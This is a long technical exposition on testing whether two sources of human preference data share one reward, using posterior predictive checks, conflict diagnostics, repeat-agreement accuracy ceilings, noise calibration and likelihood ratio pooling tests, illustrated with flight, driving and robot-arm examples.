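Gelman and colleagues recommend choosing statistics according to what the model is for. They mention models that estimate a population's median very well but its total badly, a problem that checking the sample total reveals. David Draper objected in a published comment on their paper that no choice of statistic is neutral, because each one implies an alternative the analyst has in mind. This is an advantage for cross-source checks, where the main alternative is that the two sources imply different trade-offs. The most useful statistics therefore respond strongly to the weights and only weakly to β.

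For demonstrations, the obvious quantities to check are average feature counts, such as the average fare and average hours. The return is a weighted sum of these, so errors in two of them can cancel in the return but still show up in the separate averages. The second group's flights cost \$89 less than predicted and take 0.9 hours longer, so the averages also show the direction of the disagreement. Averages can still hide errors that cancel across situations. For example, a driver might take the motorway more often than predicted in the rush hour and less often on quiet mornings. The analyst should therefore also compare the predicted and observed frequency of each action in each situation.

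For comparisons, the analyst can group the pairs by their difference in a feature, such as fare, and compute for each group how often people chose the option with the higher predicted return. If this rate is lower than in the simulations for every group, the answers may be noisier than the model assumes. If it is lower only where the fares differ greatly, a wrong weight on fares is a more likely explanation.

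Decisiveness measures how firmly people answer. The model predicts that travellers split evenly between A and D, and that half of them would give the same answer if asked twice. If 95% instead repeated their first answer, the even split would come from two groups with firm and opposite preferences, and a single reward for all travellers would describe neither group.

A cycle occurs when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a traveller who compares each pair of these three flights once will produce a cycle in either direction about 6% of the time at β = 1 and 17% at β = 0.5. The rate cannot exceed 25%, which it reaches when every answer is a coin toss. A rate clearly above 25% would rule out every reward under this choice model.

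### A check on human choices

Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, used such checks to test the Boltzmann model's assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. This assumption is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Participants saw a picture of a food and picked the most similar one from three or four others. The model had the Boltzmann form, with a similarity score for every item in place of the return. The statistic was chi-squared, the sum of the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

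In one survey, 207 people answered questions designed to provoke violations. In one pair of questions, the options included a kiwi, a raspberry and a third fruit. More people chose the kiwi when the third fruit was a strawberry, and more chose the raspberry when it was a green pear. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.041 for the whole survey and 0.0056 for a second survey, which used randomly composed questions.

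A classical test with the same statistic gave 0.000015 and 0.00002. Part of this difference is probably because the Bayesian check used the same answers for fitting and checking, which makes it more lenient. Corrêa and colleagues found a similar difference in simulations where they added random shifts to similarity scores whose standard deviation was 2. The classical test detected the violation once the shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.2, while the posterior predictive check detected it only at about 0.3.

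They then added such shifts to the model itself, and it passed the check on both surveys, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.52. For both surveys, the estimated shifts were about 14% as large as the spread of the similarity scores. This ratio is more informative than the p-values because it measures how far people depart from the assumption.

A mixture of people with different but consistent tastes could produce the same violations, so Corrêa and colleagues also checked whether their participants were alike. For each of 148 people, they computed how improbable that person's answers were under the group's choice frequencies. Their test statistic was the difference between the highest and lowest values. The p-value was 0.03, rising to 0.27 when they removed one outlier, and they concluded that the population was fairly homogeneous. However, this statistic mainly detects individuals with unusual answers.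 If half the participants had opposite tastes to the other half, everyone's answers could be about equally improbable, and the check would not detect the split.

### Splitting the evidence

Medical statisticians often estimate one quantity from several kinds of data, and they have developed a check that compares estimates instead of predictions. Marshall and Spiegelhalter proposed it in 2007 for models of related groups, and Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, extended it to evidence of any kind. The analyst splits the data into two independent parts, computes a posterior for the shared quantity from each part alone, and examines the difference δ between a draw from one and a draw from the other. If the parts agree, zero is a plausible value of δ. The conflict p-value is

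2 × min{P(δ > 0), P(δ < 0)}.

In one application, on HIV screening in prenatal clinics, they use 12 data sources to estimate quantities such as the infection rate in each risk group. They compare the direct evidence on a quantity with what all the other sources imply about it.

For the second group of travellers, the natural quantity to compare is the value of an hour, a ratio of two weights in which β cancels out. Suppose the comparisons give \$100 with a standard deviation of \$10. The bookings give about \$70 with a standard deviation of about \$8. The difference is \$30 with a standard deviation of about \$13, and the conflict p-value is about 0.02. The predictive check gave a much smaller probability for the same posterior, 0.09%. Even at \$70 an hour, the model predicts about five bookings of D, and there were none. A check that reduces the bookings to their best-fitting value of an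 hour misses this discrepancy, while A minus D partly reflects it.

The split expresses the conflict in dollars per hour, which is easier to judge than a tail probability. Each posterior needs a prior with little influence of its own, and Presanis and colleagues generally recommend the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice. Each source must also determine the quantity, so with a neural-network reward the analyst would compare something like the difference in return between two complete trips. If several quantities matter, a joint test can compare the vector of differences with its covariance.

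Unreliable evidence limits how strong a conflict can appear. Presanis and colleagues consider a diagnostic test that is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If the test is positive for an extremely rare disease, their measure of consistency between the result and the disease's known rarity falls only to 0.1, because one in ten healthy people tests positive.

Yang and colleagues object that an ordinary split doesn't show the kind of conflict. Their alternative adds a parameter for a suspected fault, such as too narrow a spread between groups, and measures how strongly the data influence that parameter. In a simulation with five groups of ten observations, this method detected one group whose mean they had shifted far from the others.

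### What a pass or a failure is worth

Presanis and colleagues warn that almost any data look plausible under a very diffuse prior, and a posterior from uninformative comparisons has the same effect. Suppose travellers book as if an hour were worth \$70, and the analyst checks A minus D on 100 bookings at the 5% level. If the comparisons put the value of an hour at \$100 with a standard deviation of \$10, the check detects the conflict about 60% of the time. With a standard deviation of \$20, it detects the conflict only about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm. The analyst should therefore simulate a conflict large enough to matter and see how often the check finds it before treating a pass as agreement. A vague posterior can also cause failures, as in the normal example from Gelman and colleagues. If the posterior includes many very large weights, most simulated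 travellers choose almost without error, and ordinary variation in the real bookings looks unusual.

Large samples have the opposite problem, because a check can detect a disagreement too small to matter. If travellers' bookings value an hour at \$98 and the comparisons put it at exactly \$100, nobody could notice the difference in 100 bookings, but in 100,000 bookings A would lead D by about 870, or six standard deviations. Yet an assistant using either value would book flight B. Gelman and colleagues distinguish practical from statistical significance for this reason. Draper replied that their p-values measure only statistical significance, and that deciding which faults matter requires a judgement about consequences. He is right about the p-values, so the analyst should also report the disagreement in dollars or minutes and ask whether it would change any decision.

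Checking many statistics brings false alarms. With 20 independent statistics and a 5% threshold, a correct model fails at least one check 64% of the time. Gelman and colleagues see no need to adjust for this, because they are only examining a model's fit from various perspectives. That is sensible for exploration, but not if a single failure counts as proof that the sources conflict. Corrêa and colleagues, who also tested their questions one by one, divided the threshold by the number of tests. In the designed survey this lowered the threshold to 0.0026, so the smallest posterior predictive p-value, 0.0066, no longer counted as a rejection. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) makes a similar adjustment for many evidence splits at once.

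Dividing the threshold is too strict when the statistics are closely related, as average fare and average hours are here. A better method is to compute the smallest p-value across all the statistics for each simulated data set, then see where the smallest p-value for the real data falls among these. Another option is to combine the statistics into one measure of how isolated the real data are. *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* (Le Mailloux, Bastide and colleagues, 2025) does this with an outlier score that compares the density of simulated data sets around the real one with the density around its neighbours. A score of 3 means that the real data lie in a region one third as dense as their neighbours' regions. This replaces many tests with one, but a high score doesn't show which statistic is responsible, so the analyst still has to examine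 them individually after a failure.

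## How much disagreement can noise explain?

A reward learned from the driver's answers may predict her trips badly because she drives less reliably than she answers. Fitting β to the trips cannot show whether this is the reason, because β falls whenever predictions fail, whatever the cause. Suppose the analyst predicts 20 trips, each a choice between two routes whose returns under the learned reward differ by 2, and the driver takes the route with the higher return 14 times. The best-fitting β is 0.42, whatever explains the other six trips. She may have been careless on them, or they may be exactly the trips on which the higher-return route crosses a high bridge, which she hates and which a reward on minutes and tolls cannot express.

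An independent measurement of her noise would help. If her β for driving turned out to be 1, she should take the better route 88% of the time, and there would be only about a 2.5% chance of six or more exceptions in 20 trips. Researchers measure noise independently by asking people the same question twice or by giving them a goal the analyst already knows.

### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a person faces a question with two options and gives her more usual answer with probability p each time, independently of what she said before. Two answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the other one, so the repeat-agreement rate is

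a = p² + (1 − p)².

The most accurate prediction is always her usual answer, which is right with probability p. Solving for p gives a cap on accuracy:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons between two chatbot answers, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 cases, or 68%. With a = 0.68, √(2a − 1) is 0.6, so the cap is 80%. A reward that predicted 75% of these choices would have a 25% error rate but be only 5 percentage points below the cap.

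The calculation assumes that p is the same for every question, which is rarely true. If a person never changes her answer to 36% of the questions and tosses a coin on the rest, her repeat agreement is again 68%, but the best possible accuracy is now only 68%. In general, the best possible accuracy lies between a and the value from the formula. If d = 2p − 1, repeat agreement is the average of (1 + d²)/2 over the questions, and the best possible accuracy is the average of (1 + d)/2. Since d is between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of that average.

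The formula also assumes that people neither remember their first answer, which would raise agreement, nor change their minds before the second, which would lower it. It allows for only two answers, but these participants could also call the responses about equal, and a switch to a tie counted as a disagreement. With only 75 repeats, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%, even if the repeats were all independent, which puts the cap between 68% and 87%.

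Participants repeated 73.9% of their "much better" answers and 58.6% of their "slightly better" answers, as we would expect if people make more errors when the gap between options is small. The ceiling on accuracy for predicting the "much better" answers is therefore somewhere between 74% and 85%. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of them, so it could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percentage points below the ceiling.

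Agreement between different people is a poor substitute for repeated judgments by the same person. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound on a model's accuracy, but by the argument above, the ceiling for predicting a randomly chosen expert could be anywhere from 71.4% to 83%. Some of the disagreement also comes from real differences in taste, which a model could predict if it knew which expert was judging.

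The same arithmetic works across sources. If both sources reflect the same preference, and a person follows it with probability p in one and q in the other, the sources agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Alice ate cake on 18 days out of 20 and picked toast in 18 comparisons out of 20, so p and q are both about 0.9, and a meal should match an answer 82% of the time. They match 18% of the time. Noise can lower the rate only to 50%, when choices in one source are random, so it can't explain Alice's case.

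Estimating β from repeat agreement also requires knowing the gap in return, and a fairly large gap works best. In the flight example, travellers would repeat their choice between B and C 61% of the time at β = 1 and 53% at β = 0.5, and it takes hundreds of repeats to tell those rates apart. For A and B, which have a larger gap, the rates are 91% and 70%.

Repeated trials measure only inconsistency. Someone who always picks the option on the left looks perfectly reliable if the layout stays the same, so the analyst should swap the sides at random. Other consistent errors are harder to expose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) gives the example of a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This rater's answers will be very stable, but the rater is answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind.

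Inconsistent people may also differ from the rest in more than how noisy their answers are. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data sets, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random errors around the same views would seldom do that, so the removed raters may also have held different views.

### Calibrating with a known reward

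The calibration method of Ghosal and colleagues, in which people pursue a reward they are given, can detect consistent errors as well, because the analyst knows which choice was right. The estimate of β is the value that maximizes

Σ [β r(c) − log Σ exp(β r(c′))],

where the outer sum runs over the choices c the person made, the inner sum runs over the options c′ available each time, and r is the known return. For single choices, this is the β at which the model expects the same average return as the person actually achieved.

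Their four calibration rewards with five queries each yield only 20 answers. If every query were a comparison with a gap of 2 and the driver got 16 right, the estimate of β would be log(16/4)/2, or 0.69, but any value from about 0.2 to 1.2 would be plausible. Ruling out noise with a calibrated β will usually require more data.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles. For each reward, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four and then tried to recover the reward from the remaining feedback. They compared the results with those from simply assuming β = 1:

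| Feedback | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Both, with the program choosing what to ask | Better, by a particularly large margin | 0.0001 |

The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The game ran at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the player did nothing. People had unlimited time for the comparisons and could see how long each path spent on each colour, so they answered almost perfectly. The study therefore shows that one person's β can differ greatly between sources, but not that demonstrations are noisier in general. The 35 trials also came from only seven people, so the small p-values deserve some caution.

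Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, because a single mistake can then nearly eliminate the true reward. Suppose the driver takes a route that is worse by 2 under her true reward. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 gives this choice a probability of 0.45 under the true reward, so it learns little from the mistake. The probability drops to 0.12 at β = 1 and about 0.00005 at β = 5. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after any such mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β increases. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at every β, and assuming too low a value only leaves the learner less certain than it could be.

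They therefore recommend erring on the low side when choosing β. This is sound advice for learning a reward, but it can mislead in a test for conflict, because a β that is too low makes almost any set of trips look compatible with the driver's answers. The analyst should instead repeat the test across the range of β consistent with the calibration data, and report a conflict only if it appears at every value.

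### Two readings of a low β

A low β can result from systematic errors as well as random ones, so it does not reveal which kind a person makes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, but who misjudged the value of their options. Some neglected later rewards, some paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, and some overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For people with both of the first two biases, assuming β = 1 led to a regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than acting at random. Fitting β treated these largely systematic errors as noise and reduced the regret to 0.11, close to the 0.05 achieved by a learner that knew the exact biases.

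For optimism, the fitted β varied from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on some rewards transferred poorly to others. At extreme levels of optimism, no reward in the set tested fitted the behaviour well at any β. A stable β does not guarantee that the learner can identify the right reward. Under severe myopia, the fitted β barely changed between rewards and the model fitted closely, but many different rewards fitted about equally well.

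Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, interpret a low β quite differently, as a sign that none of the rewards the robot can represent explains the person. Their robot infers the weights θ and β together:

P(θ, β | x) ∝ P(θ, β) × exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′)),

where x is the demonstrated trajectory, Φ(x) lists its feature totals, and the sum runs over the trajectories x′ that were possible. The minus signs are there because the weights measure costs. The vector θ always has length 1, which fixes its scale. In practice, they used 19 weight vectors, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sampled trajectories in place of all possible ones. If the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ, the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

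In a test of this interpretation, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot knew three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β on the correct weights. When they were told to keep it away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, the posterior spread over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β. Both results fit the interpretation.

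In two further tests, β did not always match whether the robot knew about the relevant feature. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot became confident that people cared about the laptop, so β was high even though the relevant feature was missing. In the second, people had to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot knew about. The best path under the robot's definition of closeness drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations looked noisy. All 12 demonstrations together still identified the right weights, with a reasonably high β.

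A second experiment, in which 12 other people pushed the arm to correct its path, gave similar evidence. The estimated β was significantly higher when a push concerned a feature the robot knew about than when it didn't.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if the robot can represent many rewards, because one of those rewards will usually fit a few demonstrations fairly well. They also acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong choice model.

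### What separates the two readings

For the driver who hates bridges, the most direct evidence is a second round of the same trips. With β at 0.42, she takes the better route 70% of the time, so if her exceptions were noise, she should repeat her choice on only 58% of trips. If she repeats it on 19 of the 20, the probability of at least that much agreement under the noise explanation is about 3 in 10,000. With 95% agreement, a reward could predict up to 97% of her choices, far more than the 70% this one predicts.

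But repeats cannot show whether a consistent error comes from the reward or from the way she pursues it. She may be indifferent to bridges but wrongly believe that they are always congested. Calibration can help distinguish the two. The analyst gives her a fully specified reward to pursue, with a stated penalty for every minute and toll. If she now crosses the bridges when she should, the problem is the learned reward rather than her driving skill. If she still avoids them, she probably misjudges the routes, although a strong enough dislike of bridges could also affect her choices in the exercise. The table lists the most likely explanations when β is low under the learned reward.

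| Repeat agreement | β with a known reward | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Noise |
| High | High | Wrong weights or a missing feature |
| High | Low | A consistent bias in how she pursues goals |
| Low | High | No settled preference, or one that changed |

None of this detects the problem with the laptop, where β was high and everything looked fine. The remedy is to collect demonstrations from different starting positions. Keeping the cup away from one's body then no longer keeps it away from the laptop, and it is harder to explain every path with a single wrong reward. Bobu and colleagues also conclude that detecting a missing feature takes more demonstrations and more diverse ones.

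### Answers that change over time

Someone who answers the same question differently on Monday and Friday may be answering noisily or may have changed her mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three of five planned sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients shuffled each time.

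On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, smaller study of the same kind of decision, reported that people changed their answers to controversial scenarios about 10% to 18% of the time over ten sessions in two weeks.

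These rates count departures from a person's usual answer, so they are not directly comparable with the 68% agreement on chatbot answers. Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will give matching answers in only 68% of pairs of repeats, so the least stable kidney scenarios were about as unstable as the chatbot comparisons. Counting departures also understates noise when there are few repeats. A person who answered six times by tossing a coin would still appear to have a usual answer, and would depart from it only 34% of the time on average.

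To look for real changes of view, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and measured how far the models' predictions agreed beyond chance. They then divided people at the median on both measures:

| Answers to repeated scenarios | Fitted models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 |
| Stable | Changing | 49 |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 |
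| Unstable | Changing | 153 |

The 55 people with unstable answers and stable models look like the clearest cases of noise around fixed weights. In both groups with stable answers, people came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, which could reflect clearer views or fatigue. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures are the hardest to interpret. Their fitted weights changed a lot, but a model with eight features fitted to 60 noisy answers will change between sessions even if the person's views do not. Answer stability and model stability were strongly correlated, at 0.65.

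Prediction over time gives better evidence. If a person's answers contain only constant noise, a model fitted to the first session should predict the last session as well as it predicts the second. For the 153 people unstable on both measures, the model's prediction errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of four analyses, and the fourth was borderline. This suggests that some of them changed their views, although growing carelessness over the sessions would produce the same pattern. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to tell from choices alone why an individual changed, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

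Psychologists who study gambling choices have a more direct method, which compares repeats within a session with repeats between sessions. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preference stays fixed within a block of trials, so any reversal there is an error, while between blocks the preference itself may change. Suppose a person's answers agree 82% of the time within a session, which implies an error rate of 10%, but only 68% of the time between sessions. If her preference on a question changes between sessions with probability c, then

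0.68 = 0.82(1 − c) + 0.18c,

which makes c about 0.22. She has reversed her view on roughly one question in five. Memory of recent answers would inflate this figure, because it raises agreement within a session more than between sessions. The kidney study included both kinds of repeat, but its stability score pools them.

Correcting for errors can also strengthen the case that an odd pattern is real. Birnbaum and Bahra found that, even after this correction, most of their participants systematically chose some gambles over others that offered at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more.

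If the driver answered comparisons in March and the trips date from June, repeating questions within a single day in March will miss any change in her preferences between the two months. It will therefore understate how much disagreement to expect, even if her comparisons and trips would have agreed at any one time. The analyst should ask her some of the March questions again in June and use the rate of agreement between the two sets of answers as the benchmark.

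## How is a shared reward tested statistically?

Repeated questions and assigned goals let an analyst measure a person's noise directly. Without them, the analyst can still test whether two sources share a reward by fitting a separate β to each source and checking whether one set of weights fits both. Economists developed this test to compare survey choices with market choices. Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, credit Ben-Akiva and Morikawa with the underlying method, published in 1990. It fits one model to both kinds of data while allowing them different amounts of noise. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, proposed a simple version of the test that runs on standard software.

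### Why identical preferences give different coefficients

Economists derive the Boltzmann formula from random utility theory. In this theory a person always chooses the option with the highest utility U, which has two parts:

U = w·x + ε,

where x lists the features the analyst can see, w holds their weights, and ε is everything else, such as unrecorded features, passing moods and measurement errors. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, stress that choices would look random to an analyst even if people were perfectly deterministic. If ε is independent across options and follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with spread σ, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann, with β = 1/σ.

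Choice data determine only the product of β and w, so software fixes the noise at a standard size and reports the products as coefficients. If the driver answers with β = 1 and drives with β = 0.5, her answers give coefficients of −1 per minute and −2 per euro, and her trips give −0.5 and −1. With enough data, a test on either coefficient alone would detect a difference, although she would pay 50 cents to save a minute in both cases.

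Swait and Louviere complained that marketing researchers often compared coefficients without allowing for differences in noise. According to Hensher and colleagues, a review of published studies in marketing, transport and environmental economics found that many reported differences in preferences were most likely differences in noise.

A quick diagnostic is to plot one source's coefficients against the other's. If the weights are the same, the points lie on a line through the origin whose slope is the ratio of the two βs. But real estimates never lie exactly on a line, and the plot doesn't show how much scatter to expect.

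### The likelihood ratio test

The test uses three models, each a special case of the one below it. K is the number of features that appear in both sources.

| Model | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Same weights, same β | K |
| Same weights, different β | K + 1 |
| Different weights | 2K |

The middle model's extra parameter is the relative scale μ, which multiplies all the coefficients in one source. The last model doesn't need μ because each source has its own coefficients, which already include that source's β.

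To fit the middle model, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, multiply every feature value in one data set by a trial value of μ, stack the two data sets, and fit a single ordinary model. They repeat this for other values of μ and keep the best. The test statistic is

−2[L_pooled − (L₁ + L₂)],

where L_pooled is the highest log-likelihood the middle model can reach, and L₁ and L₂ are the highest that separate models reach on each source. It cannot be negative, because separate models could always copy the pooled one. (Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, print it with the opposite sign.)

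Separate weights will fit a little better even when the true weights are identical. In large samples this accidental improvement follows a chi-squared distribution, whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters:

2K − (K + 1) = K − 1.

These K − 1 parameters are the exchange rates between features. The driver has two features and therefore one exchange rate. The analyst rejects shared weights at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. With only one feature there is nothing to test, because rescaling can turn any negative weight into any other negative weight.

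If the test of the weights finds no significant difference, a second test with one degree of freedom compares the middle model with the first model to check whether β differs. The weights are tested first because a ratio of βs has no clear meaning when the weights differ.

Hensher and colleagues also count K − 1. Jin and colleagues count 2K − 1, because their model lets tastes vary between people and estimates an average and a spread for each weight. Some models also include a constant for each option, such as a general liking for the motorway. Hensher and colleagues leave these constants out of the test because the constants absorb the average effect of whatever the analyst omitted, and that effect may differ between a survey and a real road.

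Bradley and Daly fitted all three models to rankings by about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm. In each of three experiments, people ranked nine versions of a bus service. Bradley and Daly treated a ranking as eight successive choices (the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on) and each of these choices as a separate source.

| Experiment | Same weights, same β | Same weights, different β | Different weights |
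|---|---|---|---|
| Service levels | −3161 | −3073 | −2898 |
| Bus stops | −2916 | −2846 | −2738 |
| Vehicles | −3022 | −2904 | −2724 |

β fell sharply down the ranking, and by the last choice it was only about a fifth to a quarter of its value for the first. Noise was not the whole explanation, however. Allowing different weights raised the log-likelihood by a further 175, 108 and 180, giving statistics of 350, 216 and 360. With eight sources the degrees of freedom should be 7(K − 1), or 35, 28 and 42. Bradley and Daly count 36, 30 and 42, but the difference hardly matters with statistics this large.

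They then repeated the analysis on simulated rankings with constant weights and constant noise. Allowing different weights improved the log-likelihood by only 15, 11 and 22, none of which was significant, so the method had not produced the effect.

Ignoring the differences in noise also distorted the trade-offs. In the simplest model of the service experiment, avoiding a change of bus was worth about as much as a 20% shorter journey. With a separate β for each rank, it was worth 2.3 times as much.

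Comparisons can have the same problem. In a Dutch survey about train services, Bradley and Daly found that β for a respondent's twelfth answer was little more than a third of its value for the second. A single β for a long session of comparisons may therefore be wrong.

Hensher and colleagues count more than a dozen tests of shared weights across different sources of preference data, with few serious rejections. In one, Morikawa compared Dutch travellers' actual choices between rail and car with their ratings of hypothetical trips. The weights were proportional, but β for the ratings was 0.27 times β for the real choices. Bradley and Daly had expected the opposite, that surveys would be less noisy than real choices because the researcher controls what people see. The direction of the difference is hard to guess, which is a good reason to estimate μ.

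### Testing the flight bookings

The two groups of travellers gave the same answers to comparisons but made different bookings. To keep the calculation simple, the table uses the comparison weights as if they were exact, so an hour is worth \$100. With those weights fixed and K = 2, each model has one more parameter than the one before.

| Model for the 100 bookings | First group | Second group |
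|---|---|---|
| Weights and β from the comparisons | −133.4 | −133.4 |
| Weights from the comparisons, β free | −119.4 | −119.4 |
| Weights free | −119.4 | −112.1 |
| Best possible fit | −119.4 | −104.2 |

For the first group, freeing β gives a statistic of 28, while freeing the weights does not improve the fit, as expected if only the noise differs. For the second group, freeing the weights gives a statistic of about 14.6 on one degree of freedom. A value at least that large would occur by chance about once in 7,500 times.

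This overstates the evidence if the comparisons leave some uncertainty. If they put the value of an hour at \$100 with a standard deviation of \$10, the pooled model can use a value of about \$81, which fits both sources fairly well. The statistic falls to about 5.6 and the p-value rises to about 0.02, the same as when the evidence was split.

The last row shows that even with free weights, the model for the second group scores 7.9 below the best possible fit, because no weights on fare and hours explain why nobody booked the fastest flight. The linear utility is therefore inadequate for these bookings, but the test assumed that its most flexible model was correct. So its result is evidence against the shared model as a whole, and not necessarily against shared weights. Hensher and colleagues likewise list different sets of options and different decision rules among the possible reasons for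 a rejection.

Suppose the travellers' employer doesn't pay for fares above \$800, so they could never book flight D. With D removed from the menu, the weights from the comparisons score −104.9 at β = 0.27, and letting them vary raises the score by only 0.7. The statistic drops from 14.6 to 1.4, and the evidence for different weights disappears. The analyst should check that each separate model fits its own source before interpreting a rejection.

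### Freeing only the weights that differ

When the test rejects shared weights, the sources may still agree about most features. In partial pooling, the analyst gives a disputed weight its own value in each source and keeps the others shared. Suppose the driver's reward has five features: minutes, tolls, bridges, traffic lights and unpaved roads. The full test has four degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 9.5. If the statistic is 19 but drops to 2 once the bridge weight can differ, the disagreement is probably about bridges. The new test has three degrees of freedom. With K features, freeing m weights leaves K − 1 − m degrees of freedom.

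Because the relative scale is also free, it can be unclear which weight has changed. Suppose the driver's answers give coefficients of −1 for minutes, −2 for tolls and −3 for bridges, and her trips give −1, −4 and −6. Doubling the coefficients from her answers makes the toll and bridge weights match, so only the minute weight differs. Without doubling, the minute weights match and the other two differ. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and the only reason to prefer the first is that it is simpler, with one weight changing instead of two. With only two features, neither explanation is simpler, because a change in either weight can produce the same change in the single exchange rate between them.

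Freeing the weight that looks worst and then testing the rest on the same data overstates agreement. The analyst can avoid this by using data from half of the people to choose which weight to free, and data from the other half to test the remaining weights.

A weight may also pass because one source contains little information about it. For each weight, Helveston and colleagues suggest calculating the survey's share of the total Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the weight moves away from its best value. In one of their simulations, increasing the number of survey answers from 750 to 3,000 raised this share from 0.41 to 0.81 and moved the pooled estimate closer to the survey's. Sample size alone is a poor guide to how much information a source contains, because thousands of purchases from similar menus may contain less than a few hundred well-designed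 questions.

### Two ways the test fails

Helveston and colleagues simulated cases where they knew the truth. Each data set had 1,500 survey answers and 1,000 purchases from menus of 15 products. Buyers cared about the price, one recorded attribute and one hidden attribute, such as a car's styling. The researchers varied whether survey respondents valued the recorded attribute as much as buyers did, and whether better-styled products cost more. They ran the test at the 10% level on 1,000 data sets per case, first with a different menu for every purchase and then with the same menu for all purchases.

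| Value in survey relative to market | Hidden attribute correlated with price | Rejections, 1,000 menus | Rejections, one menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | No | 100% | 88% |
| Same | No | 11% | 81% |
| Double | No | 100% | 92% |
| Half | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Same | Yes | 100% | 85% |
| Double | Yes | 12% | 80% |

With many menus and no correlation, the test works as it should. It always detects a real difference, and it wrongly finds a difference about 10% of the time when preferences are identical.

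A one-unit rise in price comes with an average improvement in styling worth half a unit, so purchases make buyers appear to mind price only half as much as they do. This doubles the apparent value of the recorded attribute. If survey respondents also overstate that value by a factor of two, both sources give the same wrong answer. The test then rejects only 12% of the time, and the pooled estimate is about twice the true value.

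The same could happen with the driver. If toll roads are also smoother and the reward has no feature for smoothness, the estimate from her trips will understate how much she minds tolls. If she also underestimates the pain of paying when the toll is hypothetical, the estimate from her answers will be too low as well. The test would pass, and a car that learned from both sources would pay too many tolls. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both estimates would converge on the wrong value.

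Even a correct rejection can be misleading. When the survey value was the same and the correlation was present, people wanted the same things in both settings, but the test rejected pooling every time because the purchase model lacked a feature. When the survey value was half, the test also rejected pooling every time, even though the two errors partly cancelled and the pooled estimate was closer to the truth than either separate estimate.

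With only one menu, the test wrongly rejected identical preferences 81% of the time. Among any 15 products, the hidden attribute will by chance be somewhat correlated with the price or the recorded attribute, and the same chance correlation affects all 1,000 buyers' choices. The test treats those choices as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, so a coincidence looks like strong evidence that preferences differ. Collecting more purchases from the same menu doesn't solve this, but the false rejection rate fell towards 10% as the number of menus grew.

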